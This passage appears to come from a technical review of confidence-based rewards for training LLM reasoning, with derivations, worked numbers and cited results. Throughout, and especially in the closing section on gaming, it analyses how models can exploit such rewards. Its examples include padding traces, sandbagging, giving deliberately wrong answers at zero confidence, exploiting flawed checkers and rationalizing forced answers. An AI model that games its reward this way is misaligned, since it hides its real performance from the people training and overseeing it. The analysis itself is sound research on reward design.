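This is a bonus of 0.71η. Gai and colleagues set η to 0.5 in the science runs, as high as 1.0 for one mathematics model, and as low as 0.01 for hard Countdown problems. They use the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, so the trace's advantage is 1.73 before the bonus. With η at 0.5, the bonus raises it to 2.09. All five steps get the same 2.09, including the one where confidence fell, so the method compares whole traces and doesn't identify which steps helped.

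Assuming the last forced answer agrees with the outcome, the bonus can't lift a wrong trace above a correct one. GRPO's division puts the two at least 2 apart, and the shaping can close at most 0.8 of that gap when η is 1.

The six weights add up to zero, so if all readings have the same value c, the score is c × 0 = 0, whatever c is:

| Gold-anchored readings | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 throughout (the model knew the answer) | 0 |
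| 0.5 throughout | 0 |
| 0 throughout (the right answer never came up) | 0 |
| The five-step trace | −0.71 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 (found the answer, then lost it) | +0.90 |

A model that is confident in the right answer from the start misses the bonus for rising confidence but is not penalized, because the penalty applies only when confidence is higher early than late. But training compares traces of the same question, so if the other traces earn the bonus, missing it has the same average effect as a penalty.

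Because the readings measure confidence in the correct answer, steady certainty in a wrong answer also scores 0, so it goes unpenalized. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) shows how much it matters which answer the confidence is measured for. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters to exploit flaws in their training, then tested whether high confidence early in a trace could identify the shortcuts. They measured success as the chance that a random shortcut trace scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

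When math questions contained hidden hints to the right answer, confidence in the gold answer scored 0.947. When the checker instead accepted any number divisible by 5, the shortcut usually led to an answer other than the gold one, and the score fell to 0.100. A self-anchored measure, based on the entropy of the first token of a forced answer, scored about 0.9 in both cases.

### When is the best time to find the answer?

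The reading at 0% comes before any reasoning, so apart from sampling noise it is the same for every trace of a question. Its weight of 0.5 shifts the whole group equally and can't favour one trace over another. The other readings determine which traces training prefers. If a model has no idea of the answer at first and becomes certain at some point, its bonus depends on when that happens:

| First checkpoint with the right answer | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
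|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus, as a multiple of η | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The highest bonus goes to a trace that reaches the answer between the 40% and 60% checkpoints. A trace that reaches it only at the end earns no more than one that reaches it in the first fifth. Confidence that climbs evenly from 0 to 1 earns 0.70η, less than a sudden jump near the middle.

These positions are percentages of the trace's length, so a model could also change its bonus by adding text, such as padding before the solution.

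### Reasoning utility and reasoning accessibility

Gai and colleagues found that models trained on outcome rewards alone remained prematurely confident on hard problems, even though an early guess on such problems is usually wrong and gets no reward. They attribute this to two factors.

Reasoning utility is how much more accurate a model is when its confidence rises gradually than when it becomes confident too early. The higher the utility, the more an outcome-only reward favours traces with gradually rising confidence. Reasoning accessibility is how likely the model is to write such traces early in training. If it almost never writes them, the reward has almost nothing to reinforce, however useful those traces would be.

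As problems get harder, accessibility falls steadily, while utility rises at first and then falls when the problems are so hard that the model fails either way. Gai and colleagues therefore expect shaping to help most on hard problems, where it can reward a partly successful trace that would get no credit under an outcome-only reward.

They tested the two factors on four Countdown tasks. Two of the tasks had similar utility, and the model ended up less prematurely confident on the one with higher accessibility. The other two had similar accessibility, and the model ended up less prematurely confident on the one with higher utility. This fits the theory, but the evidence for each factor comes from a single pair of tasks.

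The estimate of utility has another problem. Gai and colleagues trained one model with η at +1 and another at −1, and took the difference in accuracy as the utility. Setting η to −1 encourages early commitment, but it also penalizes a trace that goes from wrong to right and rewards one that finds the right answer and then loses it. When all eight answers to a question are wrong, the reversed shaping is the only signal, and it discourages late progress towards the right answer. Some of the lost accuracy could come from these effects.

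Gai and colleagues also expect larger models to benefit more, because larger models are more prone to premature confidence. Across Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of prematurely confident traces on chemistry questions rose with size before any reinforcement learning, both among all traces and among correct ones. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' findings, but larger models also know more answers without having to work them out, so competence alone could produce the trend. The accuracy gains on science questions didn't rise steadily with model size (4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points, from smallest to largest).

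### The conflict with SHAPE and SPAE

SHAPE (Ai and colleagues) and SPAE (Wu and colleagues) are designed to encourage a model to reach the answer quickly. Suppose a second trace of the same question starts at 0.02, jumps to 0.95 in its first step and stays there. Ignoring the discount for length, SHAPE adds 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.28 to the advantage of that step, compared with 0.01 for the first step of the original trace. SPAE also rewards the jump, and if the model's confidence passes a threshold, SPAE reduces the credit for later steps. Progressive confidence shaping gives the fast trace a bonus of 0.47η and the slower, original trace 0.71η. The lower bonus applies to every token of the fast trace, including those in the step that found the answer.

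The methods are more alike in how they treat what follows the solution. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and then checks its answer for another 4,000. It has the answer at the 20% checkpoint, so its shaping bonus is 0.5η. If it checks for only 1,000 tokens, it has the answer halfway through and the bonus rises to 0.9η. Progressive confidence shaping therefore discourages very long checks, as SPAE does. But if the model stops as soon as it has the answer, which SPAE encourages, the bonus falls back to 0.5η.

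Ai and colleagues' sandbagging criticism of MRT applies better to progressive confidence shaping. MRT gives its bonus only to the text after a low reading. Progressive confidence shaping gives the bonus to the whole trace, so training also reinforces the early text that kept the reading low. Even on a question the model can answer immediately, a trace with readings of 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 gets a bonus of 0.4η, while one that is right throughout gets none.

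### Rationalization or competence?

Several experiments from 2026 support the view that models write reasoning to justify an answer they have already chosen. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, using each model's internal activations just before it began reasoning to predict its final answer. On three of the four tasks, the predictor ranked a random question the model went on to answer "yes" above a random one it answered "no" more than 90% of the time for nearly every model.

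They then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was reasoning. The model often changed its answer and sometimes invented facts to support the new one. In one trace, it claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did a similar experiment on models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. Their intervention reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The model's reasoning often justified the new decision.

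These interventions show that a model can rationalize an answer forced on it, but not that it does so whenever it settles on an answer early. Early commitment also isn't universal. In logical deduction, the fourth task in the study by Cox and colleagues, the final answer was harder to predict before the reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy substantially for most models, including from 65.4% to 89.6% for one 9-billion-parameter model.

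In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for competence. They tested much larger models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and trained a small classifier to predict the model's final answer from its activations. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the classifier was at least 90% confident from start to end in 215 of R1's 522 traces. When they stopped R1 as soon as the classifier was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

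On the harder questions of GPQA, R1's answer became predictable only gradually, at about the pace that a reader could infer it from the text, as one would expect if the model needed the reasoning. The pattern was weaker in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers became predictable somewhat before the text revealed them, even on GPQA.

Reasoning can also do something between deriving an answer and rationalizing it, by making a model surer of an answer it already favours. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) finds that when a model that predicts future events is forced to answer immediately, its answer matches its usual one on 67% of test questions, but it still spreads its probability over several candidates. On about two thirds of the questions, reasoning concentrates that probability on the leading candidate. This added confidence might be justified if the reasoning weighs real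 evidence.

Rationalization and competence can also occur in the same trace. A model that knows an answer may still give a careless, unreliable explanation for it. Stopping early then saves computation and loses little. But if people need to check the explanation, its flaws matter even when the answer is right. Gai and colleagues care about both accuracy and the explanation, while SHAPE and SPAE are designed to achieve accuracy with fewer tokens.

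Whether a trainer should discourage early certainty therefore depends partly on the questions. For their mathematics runs, Gai and colleagues kept only problems the starting model solved in fewer than 40% of its attempts. This removes most of the questions the model could reliably answer without reasoning, where early certainty would be harmless. But the model improves during training and may become able to answer some of the remaining problems immediately.

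## What must be true of the model's confidence?

Confidence rewards differ on when a model should become sure of its answer, but they all use its probabilities as evidence about its reasoning. This requires several assumptions, and a model can satisfy some but not others. Confidence readings at different points in a trace must be consistent with one another (coherence). They must rank better points above worse ones, even if the numbers are too high or too low. Equal gains in confidence must represent roughly equal progress. A forced answer must reflect what the trace has established so far. A given reading must also keep the same meaning as training changes the model.

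### Coherence and PACR's proof

PACR's supporting proof (Proposition 1 in Yoon and colleagues) shows that the steps a model writes after seeing the gold answer don't, on average, lower its log-confidence in that answer.

Write Y for the gold answer and h for the next step, and leave out the question and the earlier steps, which appear in every term. The gain is

C = ln p(Y | h) − ln p(Y)

Bayes' rule gives p(Y | h) = p(h | Y) × p(Y) / p(h). Here p(h) is the probability that the model writes the step in the ordinary way, and p(h | Y) is the probability that it writes the step after seeing the answer. Substituting this into the gain cancels p(Y):

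C = ln [p(h | Y) / p(h)]

The average over steps written with the answer in view is then

E[C] = Σ p(h | Y) ln [p(h | Y) / p(h)]

This sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, which completes the proof.

During training, however, the model writes its steps without seeing the answer. Averaging the same gain over those steps gives a companion result:

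E[C] = Σ p(h) ln [p(h | Y) / p(h)] ≤ 0

This is minus a KL divergence, with the two distributions in the opposite order. If a model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule, its log-confidence in the gold answer can't rise on average during ordinary reasoning.

A small example shows both results. The gold answer has a probability of 0.30, and the model is equally likely to write step A, which raises this to 0.50, or step B, which lowers it to 0.10:

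| | Step A | Step B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log gain | +0.51 | −1.10 | |
| Chance of the step in ordinary reasoning | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.29 |
| Chance of the step given the gold answer | 0.83 | 0.17 | +0.24 |

In ordinary reasoning, the average probability stays at 0.30. The average logarithm of the probability falls, because a drop from 0.30 to 0.10 lowers the logarithm more than a rise from 0.30 to 0.50 raises it.

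Neither result implies that a step that raises confidence is sound. The proof doesn't assume that Y is correct or that the step h is a valid inference. If Y is the wrong answer 555, the proof still holds, and steps written given 555 as the answer will on average raise the model's confidence in 555.

The simplified gain also shows that PACR, at least in a coherent model, rewards steps that the model would be more likely to write if it already knew the answer. Such a step may be a key lemma, but it may also be a slanted argument for a conclusion fixed in advance. Yoon and colleagues assume that a capable model, once told the right answer, will reason towards it faithfully and logically, because modern models "excel at rationalization". Gai and colleagues, however, regard rationalization as a source of flawed reasoning. A model that writes towards a known answer will produce something that leads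 there, whether or not the argument is sound.

If the model is coherent, PACR's observation that confidence in the gold answer rises more consistently in correct traces would also be weaker evidence about reasoning quality. Keeping only the traces that end in 540 has the same effect on a coherent model's steps as telling it in advance that the answer is 540. By Proposition 1, those traces should show gains on average, regardless of how good their reasoning is.

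### Why useful reasoning breaks coherence

The proof applies Bayes' rule to probabilities that come from different prompts. The model computes p(h | Y) when it generates reasoning from the question and the answer, and p(Y | h) when it is given the question, the reasoning and then the probe. It computes these probabilities separately, and nothing in its training forces them to be consistent.

Forced answers must violate coherence in any model that benefits from reasoning. Suppose a model gives the gold answer a probability of 0.02 before it starts reasoning, and solves the question in 25% of its traces. The probability at the end of the trace must then average at least about 0.25 across all traces, but in a coherent model the average would still be 0.02. The average rises because the model had all the information at the start but hadn't yet done the calculation, so the violation isn't a defect.

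The companion result can allow for this with one extra term. If p₀ is the reading before a step and m is the average reading after it, then

average gain in ordinary reasoning = ln(m / p₀) − a KL divergence

Over the whole trace in the example, the extra term is ln(0.25/0.02) = 2.53, so the average gain can be positive. But the formula doesn't show why m is higher than p₀. The model may have worked something out, or it may just have become more likely to give a short answer in the required format.

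*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested a different consequence of coherence, that the current belief can't predict the direction of the next change. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned each step a belief between 0 and 1. The researchers then fitted a line that predicts the change in belief from the belief before it, which has a slope of zero for a coherent reasoner.

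The slope was positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought setups, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. It averaged 0.037 for the forecasting questions and 0.103 for the opinion questions. With a slope of 0.037, a belief of 0.8 changes by 0.022 more per step than a belief of 0.2. This difference is small but can add up over a long trace. On the forecasting questions, setups with larger slopes tended to predict less accurately.

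Random error in the belief scores can't explain the positive slopes, because a score that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a fall, which would push the slope below zero. But GPT-4o judged only the text, so a model that had already settled on an answer and revealed it gradually would also produce a positive slope. The study includes no mathematics and no forced answers. If forced answers drift in the same way, a model that leans towards the gold answer will be rewarded for steps that add nothing.

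### Ranking without calibration

Confidence rewards don't strictly need calibrated probabilities, because GRPO compares traces of the same question. Suppose a model is consistently overconfident, so that its confidence is always 0.9 when it should be 0.6 and 0.97 when it should be 0.8. Its confidence still rises at the same steps, so Sparse-PACR, which only counts rises, gives exactly the same scores as it would with calibrated confidence. SPAE is more vulnerable to overconfidence because it compares its potential with a fixed threshold of 0.9.

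Overconfidence does matter when a reward uses the size of a gain, because it changes how much room is left:

| State of the model | Reading for the gold answer | Largest possible rise | Largest possible log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the gold answer, calibrated | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Leans towards the gold answer, overconfident | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Leans towards a wrong answer, calibrated | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
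| Leans towards a wrong answer, overconfident | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 |

When a model is overconfident, a step that confirms a correct guess can earn almost no reward, even if the guess needed confirming. A step that overturns a wrong guess can earn almost three times as much reward on the logarithmic scale as it would in a calibrated model.

The ranking of traces fails if measured confidence is distorted by different amounts in different traces. For example, if assertive wording alone raises measured confidence, a bad trace written assertively can rank above a good one written hesitantly.

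In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on correctness alone and reported its ranking and calibration separately. They took the average probability of the model's answer tokens as its confidence. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. This average is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for perfect calibration. To measure ranking, they calculated how often a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one (0.5 is chance).

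On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the calibration error was very poor, at 0.36, but the ranking score of 0.72 was the best of the seven methods compared. Probabilities can therefore rank answers well even when they are badly calibrated. On mathematics, where most confidence rewards have been tried, the calibration error was lower, at 0.26, but the ranking score was only 0.52, so these probabilities hardly ranked the answers at all. These figures are for final answers to different questions, so they don't directly measure whether the probabilities correctly rank unfinished traces of one question, as a confidence reward requires.

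### When does certainty go with correctness?

A reward based on self-anchored confidence also requires the gold answer to become more probable when the model becomes surer of its own answer. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) formalize this condition by requiring the log-probability of the correct answer to rise, on average, among steps that lower the entropy of the model's answer. They prove that falling entropy doesn't guarantee this rise. For example, a model can go from undecided to certain of a wrong answer.

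They then examined sixteen open models. Along each trace, they calculated the correlation between the entropy of the model's answer and the negative log-probability of the gold answer. A positive correlation means that certainty and correctness rise together, and a negative one means that the gold answer becomes less probable as the model becomes surer. Six of the models show the range of results on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition algebra (from the MATH dataset):

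| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base model | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base model | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Specialized in mathematics | 0.50 | −0.54 |
| 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Trained for reasoning | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Training the base model further usually strengthened the link. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the negative correlations on MATH to problems that are too hard for the model. That seems plausible for the smallest models but odd for the one distilled from R1, since R1 distillations are usually good at competition mathematics. Gemma-2-2B, an instruction-tuned model with only 2 billion parameters, had a correlation of +0.21.

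The answer processing may be responsible, because it counted every output the parser couldn't read as the same "null" answer. A model that often gave unreadable answers would therefore appear very certain while giving the gold answer little probability.

PACR trains Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, one of the model-dataset pairings with a strongly negative correlation. The correlation doesn't directly affect PACR, which measures the gold answer's probability rather than the model's certainty. But a reward for certainty alone could train that model in the wrong direction on many traces, which supports Wu and colleagues' decision in SPAE to combine certainty with a measure anchored to the gold answer.

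### Do equal gains mean equal progress?

On PACR's logarithmic scale, raising the gold answer's probability from 0.00000001 to 0.000001 gives the same gain, ln 100 ≈ 4.6, as raising it from 0.01 to 1. Methods that estimate the probability by sampling answers would almost certainly miss the first increase. Even at a probability of 0.000001, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight samples is about eight in a million, so the estimate would almost certainly be zero both before and after.

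A good argument for the logarithm is that it gives equal reward to steps that narrow the candidates by the same factor. Suppose the answer is one of a million candidates, and each of three steps rules out 99% of those that remain. The gold answer's probability goes from 0.000001 to 0.0001, then to 0.01, then to 1. Each step raises the natural log of the probability by 4.6. Subtracting the probabilities themselves would give the last step 0.99 and the other two less than 0.01 each.

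But this argument assumes that a model's very small probabilities are meaningful. Language models tend to repeat numbers that are already in the text. If the correct answer to a question is 540, a step that mentions in passing that the angles of a pentagon add up to 540 degrees might make that answer a hundred times more probable, even if the question has nothing to do with pentagons. PACR would reward this step as highly as one that produced the same increase by ruling out wrong answers. Calibration tests can't easily check such small probabilities, because testing whether answers with a probability of one in a million are right that often would take many millions of candidate answers.

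The logarithm also has no lower limit, so when Dense-PACR scales a group's sums from 0 to 1, one extreme value can squeeze the rest into a narrow range. If seven traces have sums between 0 and 1 and the eighth has a sum of −12, the seven are scaled to between 0.92 and 1.00. The confidence signal then does little more than mark the eighth trace as bad.

### Does a forced answer reflect the reasoning?

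Confidence estimated from sampled answers is noisy. If the gold answer's true probability is 0.5, the share of correct answers among ten samples has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.16. A trainer would need about 200 samples at each of two points for a rise of 0.1 between them to be twice its standard error. Averaging over many traces removes much of this noise, but this means training needs many traces.

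Computing the gold answer's probability directly avoids the sampling noise, but that probability may depend mostly on whether the trace has already written down an answer. Damani and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of their answer-token probabilities to this. Their model typically committed to an answer while reasoning, so by the time it reached the answer tokens it was mostly copying, and their probability was high whether the answer was right or wrong.

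Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, reject the final answer's probability for the same reason and instead use the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. But that measures how predictable the response's wording is to the model, not how confident the model is in the conclusion. A response full of standard phrases can have a high value even if its conclusion is a guess.

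One result appears to show that predictable wording is nevertheless a good sign. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 8,000 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to the 500 problems of MATH500. They ranked the steps by the average log-probability of their tokens, and again by the score from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. They compared the two rankings with nDCG, a measure from search-engine research that is 1 for perfect agreement and gives the most weight to the top of the list. The nDCG was 0.90, which they describe as strong agreement.

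That number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because nDCG can be high even for a random order. Suppose a trace has ten steps, and the reward model gives nine of them 0.9 and one 0.1. If the measure covers all ten steps, a random order scores about 0.97 on average, and even the worst order scores 0.85. Wang and colleagues don't report what a random order would score on their data. Both models also come from the Qwen family, so they may be biased toward the same kind of text.

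The comparison also doesn't test the quantity PACR uses, which is the change in the gold answer's probability from one step to the next. A routine line of algebra is highly predictable and usually correct, so it would get high values on both of Wang and colleagues' scores while bringing the answer no closer. An unexpected substitution could get low values on both and still bring the answer closer.

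Their training results provide some indirect support. Their method removes the advantage from the 30% of steps with the lowest confidence in correct traces, and from the 30% with the highest confidence in failed ones. The method averaged 54.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.4% when they chose the steps at random. SHAPE uses uncertainty in the opposite way, giving more of a segment's credit to the tokens where the model was least sure. Both papers report improvements, so low confidence within a trace doesn't have one agreed meaning.

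### Does a reading keep its meaning during training?

In PACR, the model being trained also produces the confidence readings. Its updates apply to the reasoning text, so they don't directly teach it to give the gold answer at the probe. But the same parameters produce the reasoning and the readings, so a reading of 0.6 may mean something different late in training than it did at the start. A frozen copy of the starting model would keep the measure fixed, but its readings would become less relevant as the trained model learned to write text that the copy would not have written.

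Ordinary reinforcement learning already changes how confident a model is. Damani and colleagues had their models state their confidence after each answer. The base model answered 39.7% of HotpotQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.53. After training on correctness alone, accuracy rose to 63.0% and calibration error fell to 0.37.

The apparently improved calibration error of 0.37 is exactly what a model gets if it claims complete certainty every time and is right 63% of the time. The ranking score was 0.50, so the model's stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On six other question sets, accuracy barely changed, while the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

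Training can also narrow the range of text a model produces. When Wang and colleagues trained with GRPO and a limit of 4,000 tokens, the entropy of the model's output fell rapidly. If forced answers narrow in the same way, eight samples will increasingly be all correct or all wrong. The confidence readings will then become more extreme without any change in the quality of the reasoning, and will no longer show small amounts of progress.

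When the reward depends directly on the model's confidence, the change can be much faster. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the reward equals the model's confidence if the response is correct and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Suppose four responses are all wrong, three with a confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.5. Their average reward is −0.8. The least confident response gets −0.5, which is 0.3 above the average, so the update makes it more likely. On hard questions, the model therefore learns to give wrong answers with low confidence.

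In a run without a safeguard, the model soon gave only wrong answers, and the probability of its responses fell by several orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by treating every confidence below 0.8 as 0.8, so lowering confidence further brought no benefit.

### Can training make confidence more accurate?

Some methods reward a model for having the right amount of confidence. In *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, Wang and Zhang (2026) measure the entropy at each number the model calculates during its reasoning. They count a number as calculated if it doesn't appear in the question. They take the highest entropy, H, and use c = exp(−H) as the confidence of the trace. A correct trace earns αc on top of its outcome reward, and a wrong one loses βc.

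They call the method confidence-calibrated, but the reward doesn't favour calibrated confidence. If a trace has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

c × [αp − β(1 − p)]

The expected reward is proportional to the confidence c, so the best confidence is always as high or as low as possible. With α = β and p = 0.7, a model does best by being completely certain. The reward encourages a model to separate likely successes from likely failures, which helps with ranking, but it doesn't train the model to report 0.7.

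The results fit this reading. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained in the standard way, high confidence was slightly more common among wrong answers, 24.4% of which had a confidence above 0.5, than among correct ones, at 20.1%. With Wang and Zhang's full method, the figures were 15.3% for wrong answers and 32.1% for correct ones. However, that method also replaces the usual supervised training with training on worked solutions that contain no numbers, so the confidence reward may not account for all of the improvement.

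The reward's effect on accuracy also depended on how confidence was measured. Across four models, each tested on six sets of word problems, using the highest entropy raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.2 points over training without a confidence reward. Using the lowest or the average entropy slightly lowered average accuracy on three of the four models. The size of the benefit is uncertain because most of the 2.2-point gain came from a single test set, where accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.9%.

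To reward calibration itself, a trainer needs a proper scoring rule, which gives its best expected score when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, is one. Damani and colleagues subtract it from the ordinary reward in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With a stated confidence q, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

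If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties and show that any bounded proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score if correctness is weighted suitably.

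The logarithmic score is proper but unbounded, and it can reward deliberate mistakes. The expected rewards for an honest confidence are:

| Chance that the answer is right | With the Brier score | With the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong on purpose, confidence 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the logarithmic score, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a confidence of zero.

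Damani and colleagues describe the reward in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) as a clipped logarithmic score. Clipping limits the penalty, but they point out that the method rewards only calibration. A model can therefore still get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence.

RLCR improved calibration on the kinds of questions used in training. On HotpotQA, its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone, and its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. On mathematics, the error was 0.10, compared with 0.26, with almost equal accuracy. RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA error was 0.09, while asking the model trained on correctness alone for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

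The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. The model trained on HotpotQA had an error of 0.21 on the six other question sets, less than half the ordinary model's but still large. Damani and colleagues also tested coherence by sampling several answers to each question and adding up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar questions, where the model was sometimes confident in contradictory answers.

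RLCR trains the confidence score that the model writes after it finishes reasoning. PACR, SHAPE and SPAE rely on forced answers in the middle of a trace, which RLCR doesn't train. A model could learn to state its confidence accurately at the end while its forced answers still give misleading readings of confidence earlier in the trace.

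## How can these rewards be gamed?

A model games a confidence reward when it raises the measured confidence without reasoning better. Researchers have documented training failures with self-anchored rewards, which increase with a model's confidence in its own answer. Gold-anchored rewards have weaknesses too, but most of these are only inferred from the formulas. The papers on PACR, SHAPE, SPAE and progressive confidence shaping don't report that their own models learned to exploit the reward. Ai and colleagues' claim that MRT encourages deliberate detours is doubtful.

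Certainty in a wrong answer can raise a self-anchored reward but not a gold-anchored one. Suppose one trace ends with a probability of 0.60 on the right answer and another ends with 0.95 on a wrong one. A self-anchored reward is 0.60 for the first and 0.95 for the second. A gold-anchored reward is also 0.60 for the first, but at most 0.05 for the second, because the probabilities of competing answers can't add up to more than 1. However, a gold-anchored reward doesn't depend on why the right answer became more probable, so two sign errors that cancel out can raise it as much as a correct derivation does.

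### Rewards for a model's own certainty

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a simple self-anchored reward called CRew in *Confidence as a Reward*. CRew is the average probability that a model gives to the tokens of a solution's final answer. To justify using it as a reward, they substitute the model's confidence for the chance that the solution is correct, which assumes the calibration that the reward would need.

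In a test of CRew as a judge, each problem had ten solutions, only one of them correct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the correct solution the highest confidence 27% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter version did so 40% of the time. Random choice would be right 10% of the time, and the smaller model picked the correct solution 13% of the time when asked to grade them. Confidence therefore helps identify correct solutions, but both models still gave a wrong solution the highest confidence on most problems.

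To train a model with CRew, Du and colleagues use the gold answer to pair correct solutions with wrong ones. They keep the pairs with the largest difference in confidence and train the model to prefer the correct solution. Two rounds of this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 27% to 39%. But if the difference is the correct solution's confidence minus the wrong one's, the selection favours pairs in which the wrong solution had low confidence, and the training data would rarely include confident mistakes, which most need correcting.

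Two other methods, RENT and Intuitor, reward certainty without using gold answers. *CONFCLIP* (Zhang et al.) describes RENT as rewarding low entropy and Intuitor as rewarding "self-certainty", the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's distribution over tokens. Self-certainty is 0 when every token is equally likely, and it has no upper limit. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each scores 2.08. If it raises the first to 0.9997 and lowers the others to 0.0001 each, its score rises to 5.52, while its entropy falls only from 0.17 to 0.003. Self-certainty can therefore keep rising long after the model is practically certain.

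### Documented failure: accuracy falls as certainty rises

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only the models' certainty as a reward. They tried self-certainty, entropy and the average log-probability of the tokens in a response. All three cover the whole response, including the reasoning, so they measure something broader than confidence in the final answer. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on the 500-problem MATH500 set changed as follows:

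| Model | Start | After 20 updates | After 40 | After 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |

Three of the five models improved at first, but only the one specialized in mathematics kept improving. The other two rewards did more damage to Qwen2.5-3B, whose training collapsed within 20 updates with the log-probability reward and within 40 with the entropy reward. In such collapses, the gradients became extremely large and the responses suddenly became very short.

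Even the early improvement in Qwen2.5-3B wasn't better reasoning. The model gave 291 right answers at the start, but 31 of them were in the wrong format and didn't count. After 20 updates it gave 289 right answers, and only one was in the wrong format. After 40 updates the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (The paper gives 235, but its own breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.)

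A gain on one benchmark can also hide a decline on another. With the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on the AIME 2025 competition. The MATH500 test stopped responses at 3,072 tokens, while the AIME test allowed 20,480, so learning to write shorter responses may have raised the MATH500 score simply by letting the model finish within the limit. The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of 26 problems, which would mean the model went from 13 correct answers to 8.

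*No Free Lunch* attributes the declines to overconfidence. In the self-certainty runs, words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" became less common, and in Qwen3-1.7B their frequency fell by more than a third. In one example, the model had to find the remainder of a polynomial division. Before training, it found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept checking until it ran out of space. After 40 updates with the entropy reward, it found the right answer and stopped. After 80, it added up the x terms incorrectly, answered −5x + 3 and didn't check. The example fits the explanation, but the researchers chose it to illustrate their point. They also infer overconfidence from wording and accuracy without measuring calibration.

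### Penalizing confident mistakes

One defence is to penalise confidence in wrong answers, as SPAE and ConfClip do, but a badly designed penalty creates a new exploit. In the documented ConfClip failure, a model trained without a safeguard learned to give wrong answers with very low confidence.

The update can make a wrong response more likely even when the group contains a correct one. Suppose one of eight responses is right, and all have a confidence of 0.9 except one wrong response, which has 0.3. The rewards are then 0.9 for the right response, −0.9 for six wrong ones and −0.3 for the low-confidence wrong one, and their average is −0.60. The low-confidence response gets an advantage of +0.30, so the update makes it more likely.

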